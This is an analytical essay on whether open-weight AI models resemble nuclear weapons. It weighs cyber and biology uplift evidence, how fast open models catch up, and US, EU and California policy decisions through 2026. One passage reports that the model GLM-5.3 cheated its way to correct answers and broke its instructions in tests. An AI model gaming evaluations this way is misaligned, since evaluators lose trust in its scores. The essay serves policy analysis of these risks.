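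Anthropic sells access to closed models and loses business to free ones, and Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) notes that a lot of money depends on the dispute. But Anthropic isn't the only source for the finding about the model's abilities. CAISI had published its own assessment twelve days earlier, ranking GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The security company Irregular also saw it complete multi-stage attacks, though Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it broke its instructions in other tests, which is a reason for some caution about its scores. By Z.ai's own figures, it is well behind the newest closed models. On ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for real flaws, it scored 54.4 per cent against 78 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to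 eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Kimi K3, which was due for open release a month before GLM-5.3's weights appeared, is the more useful comparison for judging marginal risk. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench. The 22-point difference from GLM-5.3's score is rough because different testers produced the two scores. K3 was already useful to attackers. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, and the two agencies judged it able to attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once someone had given it network access, as TechInformed reported. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps in the simulated attack.

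More than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert pointed this out on 6 October and thought it weakened the case for banning open models. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because victims often discover break-ins months later and a hacker with a private copy leaves no account for investigators to trace. Still, if releasing GLM-5.3 had been much like putting a bomb on a supermarket shelf, someone would probably have noticed the harm within a month.

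The documented misuse is more modest. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware that used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write commands for searching victims' computers. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to hackers working for Russian military intelligence. A competent programmer could have written those commands, so the model added very little. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe expects recent models to help attackers more, including with finding unknown flaws and running long scams on many victims at once. Open-weight image generators have already done clear harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders were using them to make sexual abuse imagery of children. None of this resembles a nuclear explosion, but some of it is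 serious, and closed services could have blocked part of it.

Hinton's argument depends most on evidence from biology, and the best experiment so far gives it limited support. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use AI models and the other only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6, so the trial doesn't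 rule out that AI slightly reduced the chance of success or that it doubled it.

Novices gained far more from AI on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. So AI readily supplied the knowledge, but laboratory work remained hard. Ng's remark about Olympic medals holds up well for the models of mid-2025. But open-weight models have since overtaken those models in general ability, so a trial from 2025 may not describe the ones people can download now. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive questions about biology than American models do.

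The baseline risk also includes misuse of closed models. In September 2026 it emerged that people had used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). A developer can close such an account, which helps, but keeping the weights private evidently doesn't eliminate the risk.

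### How long a capability can be withheld

The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American nuclear test, even with spies inside the American bomb project, while AI developers catch up in months. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on an index of hacking ability. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months for open models from that spring and early summer, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. For general ability, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months for the period since January 2026.

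*How far behind are open models?* compared results on seventeen benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the public benchmarks probably understate the lag somewhat.

Mythos Preview illustrates the effect of such a lag. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. The company gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, as Fasano and colleagues report. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August and released the weights about two weeks later under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). The defenders' head start lasted between four and five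 months.

That is less time than it seems, because once a flaw is found, someone must still write a fix, test it and get users to install it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who are slow to update (Mozilla, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). A flaw that defenders found in July could easily have still been unpatched on many machines when GLM-5.3 became public.

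Lambert has objected that an attacker needs computing power and the software around the model as well as the weights, according to 4o4-ai's summary of his argument. A model like Kimi K3, with nearly three trillion weights, takes up about 1.5 terabytes even when heavily compressed, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. But renting the hardware or paying a host is cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models in its comparison. A host may notice what a customer is doing, but that protection does not last long, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less.

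If these patterns hold, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will be available for download about half a year later, and will run on a private computer with no outside supervision about half a year after that. A developer who withholds the weights gives everyone the first half-year of warning, and possibly some of the second. There is a warning period only if the ability appears in a closed model first and somebody tests for it. According to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already believe that nobody can confine offensive AI to well-meaning users.

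### Attack and defence

Hinton's joke about open-sourcing nuclear weapons works because sharing them would help no defender. But AI has clearly helped people defend software. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous fourteen months. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that defenders finally have a chance to win decisively.

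Mozilla's success fits LeCun's idea of good AI beating bad AI. But Mozilla had a closed model that attackers could not use, so its success is evidence for giving defenders a head start and only weak evidence for giving everyone the model. Z.ai argues that access should be wide because restricted programmes leave out small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. At launch it listed 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in 269 open-source projects, but it too had done this work before the public had the weights.

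Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, is a better example of wide access. It used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its head, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* contrasts this with the view of Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

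Recent experiments with security patches support Papadatos on the question of speed. An attacker can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then target anyone who has not yet installed it. Turning a patch into an exploit used to require scarce experts. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits by itself from eighteen recent Firefox patches, and eight more from twenty-one patches to the core of Windows. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, had the same ability. For six Firefox releases, the model turned fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped into working exploits, at about $1,000 each.

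Wide access to good AI therefore probably makes the best-defended software safer and the worst-defended more dangerous. A browser that updates itself can be patched in days, and its makers may well gain more from AI than attackers do. An old hospital machine may wait years for an update, if one ever comes, and AI does nothing to speed up the installation.

In biology, every defender is in the hospital's position. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, but no Western regulator authorised a vaccine until that December, and most of the world waited months or years more to receive one. AI may shorten the design work, but a vaccine still needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. LeCun's argument that the good AI will keep up is weakest here. The main protection is that attackers need laboratory skill, which the novices of 2025 mostly failed to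 acquire.

Scott Alexander, whose 1920s parable opened this dispute, now relies partly on that protection. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he describes himself as neutral on open weights. In 2015 he had assumed that anyone with a copy of an AI could improve it as well as its makers could. He now thinks that closed models about six months ahead will give warning of what is coming. He also notes that the median recorded bioterrorist incident outside state programmes killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that governments will ban open weights after the first small disaster.

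Alexander concedes that attempts are so rare, and progress so fast, that there may be no small disaster before a large one. He does not address the further problem that a ban after the first attack would stop the next release but leave the model the attacker used, and every other model published by then, on people's computers.

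## Effect on law and government policy

Politicians have heard the nuclear comparison since 2023, and governments have since made many decisions about open weights. Evidence of its influence would be a decision-maker or an official text giving it as a reason, or a rule treating weights like fissile material, which nobody may legally hold or transfer without permission, whatever their purpose. A comparison can sway officials who never write it down, so a lack of such evidence makes influence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

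Laws and policies on model weights could also be explained by rivalry with China, the commercial interests of companies that lobby governments, or incidents such as leaks and unexpectedly capable releases. Where one of these fits a policy's timing and stated reasons better than the comparison does, the comparison probably made little difference.

### Decisions from 2023 to 2025

Richard Blumenthal called the comparison "apt" at the Senate hearing of July 2023, the clearest example of a politician adopting it. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, records that Blumenthal had been reading a biography of Robert Oppenheimer and found the thought of nuclear bombs and atomic energy "inescapable" whenever he considered AI.

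The witnesses' proposals drew less on the comparison with nuclear weapons. Bengio's most drastic suggestion was that governments should stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models, which he thought feasible because few companies could train them. He made it early in the hearing, in answer to a question about elections. His example of misuse was somebody cheaply tuning a public model to act as an internet troll, and he quoted Hinton's line about bombs only much later. His other requests, for licences and independent audits, have precedents in many industries. Russell drew on the rules for nuclear power stations. He recalled that designers once had to show that a major core accident would happen no more than once in 10,000 years, and that the standard is now once in 10 million. Amodei compared AI models to cars and aeroplanes.

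The senators were interested partly because of past incidents. Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley had already written to Meta about the leak of its first LLaMA model, and Blumenthal mentioned people who had adapted an open image generator to make sexual images of others without their consent. Hawley mainly feared that a few companies would control AI, and a ban on open weights would make that more likely. The hearing led to no federal restriction on releasing weights.

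In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the release of model weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected 332 public comments and published its findings in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA accepted Hinton's premises that a release is irreversible and that fine-tuning can strip out the safeguards. The French company Mistral AI had already released a model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party can control it.

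NTIA nevertheless advised against restricting open weights "at this time". It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and told the government to keep monitoring, among other things, how far open models lagged behind closed ones. It assessed marginal risk so that open models would not face stricter rules than equally dangerous technologies. Nuclear regulators control a kilogram of plutonium without waiting for this sort of evidence. NTIA acknowledged that, under its approach, the evidence for a restriction might arrive only after somebody had built or released the dangerous model.

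California came closest to enacting a law that Hinton's side wanted. Senate Bill 1047, which the state legislature approved in August 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon. Amendments limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer still controlled, because developers cannot shut down copies held by others.

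Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig wrote a joint letter supporting California's Senate Bill 1047. All four had already made or repeated a comparison between open releases and bombs or uranium, but in the letter they argued that AI faced less regulation than sandwich shops and hairdressers. LeCun and Ng opposed the bill, Ng because it regulated a technology instead of its applications. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. He also objected, much as Ng had, that the bill ignored whether people would use a system in a high-risk setting. The bill would have let a company publish its weights after assessing the risk, so it was closer to Russell's point about liability than to a ban on selling uranium. Its successor, Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires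 large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but leaves them free to release weights.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued an export rule that put the weights of the most powerful closed models on the same kind of control list that governments use for sensitive nuclear equipment, under a new category, 4E091. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule excluded weights that a developer had released publicly. A company would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in a country the United States distrusted, but not to publish them for anyone to download. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of open models currently outweighed their risks. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because controlling them would achieve little.

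The AI Diffusion Rule's exemption for published model weights is nearly the reverse of nuclear law, which has no exemption for uranium given away to the public. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it burdened American companies and offended friendly countries.

In July 2025 the same administration published its AI Action Plan, which encourages open models but leaves the choice between open and closed release to developers. The plan says that open models have "geostrategic value" because businesses and universities around the world may adopt them as standards, and the United States wants those standards to be American. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel cite the plan as part of a wider trend "from Brussels to Beijing" and complain that governments have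 left the risks largely unaddressed. Competition with China led the administration to encourage the spread of American models, whereas the comparison with nuclear weapons implies restricting it.

The European Union's AI Act places fewer duties on developers of open models. They need not prepare some of the technical documentation required of other developers, but they must still respect copyright and summarise their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble notes that compliance may be harder to ensure after an open release. The Commission may ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but this power is much less effective for open models because other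 people keep the copies they have downloaded.

### Closed American models and open Chinese ones in 2026

The strictest control so far applied to two closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Cody explains in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic had agreed to further safeguards. Cody argues that the controls were hard to sustain while similar capabilities remained available elsewhere.

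Under American law, showing other sensitive technology, including nuclear technology, to a foreign engineer in Ohio also counts as exporting it. The June directive is therefore closer in form to nuclear controls than any other decision described here. But it applied to models whose weights Anthropic had not released, so it had no bearing on Hinton's claim about release. Khawam notes that the government was treating access to a hosted model as an export. Customers sent questions to Anthropic's machines and received answers, and no weights crossed a border. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, describes the controls as "unprecedented".

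That same month the government held off acting against DeepSeek, a company that does publish its weights. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which bars American companies from dealing with a listed firm without a licence. The administration delayed the listing to avoid friction with Beijing. Officials would hardly have put trade diplomacy ahead of stopping the supplier if they had thought of published weights as loose uranium.

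The argument over Chinese models intensified in July, when Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes K3 as the largest open-weight model to date. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. A week earlier, Axios had reported that officials were looking for ways to limit American use of Chinese models. According to a summary of that report in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), the officials were considering limits on government purchases, regulatory pressure and security warnings, any of which might discourage companies from using the models without an outright ban.

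US officials said they objected mostly to copying. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) adds that there was no evidence that K3 was distilled from Anthropic's Mythos. An August article in Tech Policy Press also describes the threatened controls as retaliation for distillation. Theft of trade secrets is a serious complaint, but it has little to do with whether a stranger could use K3 to kill people.

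Twenty-five companies, led by Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, answered on 24 July with an open letter. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google joined within days, and more than 200 others eventually followed. The letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), doesn't mention nuclear weapons. It concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But it argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be single points of failure that someone could breach or misuse. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to fund computing power for start-ups and researchers.

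Many of the letter's signatories stand to gain from open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the machines. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models. But commercial interest doesn't fully explain who signed, since OpenAI and Google also sell access to closed models and did sign.

Amodei explained his reasons in a statement Anthropic published the same month. He denied ever asking for a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He disagreed with the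 letter on defence because he feared that attackers would have the advantage in biology. His critics remain suspicious, and the Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* names Anthropic as a primary opponent of open models, alongside think-tank analysts who study cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

By the autumn, Washington had not banned Chinese open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) said in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in October that no Chinese developer had been added to the Entity List over distillation. In November the administration was considering a milder measure that would make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters' sources, quoted in The Jerusalem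 Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, said the aim was to discourage reliance on Chinese models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. This proposal fits poorly with the nuclear comparison, since a disclosure rule would be an odd response to the sale of bomb material.

Government testing of new models could still be extended to open-weight models. A presidential order of June 2026 called for a framework for testing advanced models before release. In August, officials told companies that the framework exempted open-weight models but that they were considering removing the exemption, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. In September, six American companies signed a separate accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign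 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord is voluntary, and no Chinese developer signed it. On 3 December the parties set deadlines for carrying it out, the first at the end of the month, but the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) noted that they had not yet fully defined which "key areas" the controls must monitor.

### Enforcing controls on published weights

Khawam argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. For an AI model, the possible chokepoints lie along the path from the chips used to train it to the person who misuses it.

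Governments can intervene earliest by controlling chips. On 16 November the Trump administration issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Chinese companies had been able to rent hardware abroad that they were not allowed to buy. The rules resemble controls on centrifuges more than controls on uranium, because they slow the production of future models but do not restrict existing ones. They may become less effective over time. Feng reports that Alibaba and a computing platform using Huawei's chips had already made their hardware compatible with Kimi K3.

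For a short time after training, model weights are quite similar to fissile material, because one company holds them in a known place. A government with authority over that company can demand tests or refuse permission to publish. The US government has that authority over Meta but not over Moonshot. A US licensing scheme might also conflict with the Constitution. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends including free speech protections in any licensing scheme either way.

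The American government faced a similar difficulty with nuclear information in 1979, when it persuaded a judge to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar material. Secrecy had failed even for information about the bomb, and the world continued to rely on controlling uranium and plutonium.

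After a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can still order websites to remove them, cloud companies to stop running them and businesses to stop using them. NTIA observed that takedowns work better against large or heavily used models, because those are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A model the size of Kimi K3 is therefore easier to restrict than a small one that runs on a laptop. But these measures mostly affect people who obey the law. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would defeat the purpose of open access and still do little about domestic misuse. Another article there predicts that shutting down American open models would send the world's universities and governments to Chinese ones. Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma also ask how a ban would affect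 digital sovereignty, the wish of countries to run important technology for themselves.

Governments can recover distributed uranium far more easily than they can recover released model weights. From the 1950s the United States supplied highly enriched uranium to research reactors in dozens of countries, and it later regretted this. Over several decades American officials arranged for the return or disposal of several tonnes of the material. They could do so because each shipment had a weight and an owner, and a reactor that sent its fuel back no longer had it, whereas a user who sends back a downloaded model still has a perfect copy.

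The measure most like nuclear control restricts synthetic DNA rather than model weights or chips. The 2025 AI Action Plan requires institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. Anyone who wants to build a virus needs physical material, whichever model advises them, and a supplier can refuse to ship it. Screening therefore still works after a dangerous model has been published, though a determined buyer may find a careless supplier. It does not help against cyberattacks, which need no such material.

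### Ng's charge that the comparison misled regulators

On the release of weights, American policy has followed Ng much more closely than Hinton. Decisions since 2023 mostly suggest that likening AI to nuclear weapons has not distorted regulators' thinking, despite Ng's long-standing complaint that it does. The senator's endorsement of the comparison led to no law, NTIA advised against restrictions, Newsom vetoed the California bill, and the export rule exempted the weights that Hinton was worried about. The Action Plan went further and promoted open models.

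Ng has a better case about what officials discuss. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists held a meeting in Washington with the Future of Life Institute, at which a senator and a congressman gave their views. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that participants often compared the arrival of AI with that of nuclear weapons, though they were discussing AI in general. An article in Lawfare that September argued that the debate over open weights focused largely on existential risk and misuse and so missed larger questions. But officials also had reasons to worry about misuse that did not depend on Hinton's comparison with nuclear weapons. At the 2023 hearing Amodei told senators about a six-month study with biosecurity experts, which had found that AI models could already supply some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though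 incompletely and unreliably.

Rivalry with China explains more of the record than either man does. It accounts for both the support for American open models in 2025 and the hostility to Chinese ones in 2026. No consistent view about the danger of weights could explain both. Another article in Lawfare describes two assumptions behind American policy, that the country can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals, and that regulating AI at home is too risky because China won't do the same. The first assumption fits the June directive, under which the government blocked the models of Anthropic, the company that open-weight advocates most often accuse of spreading fear.
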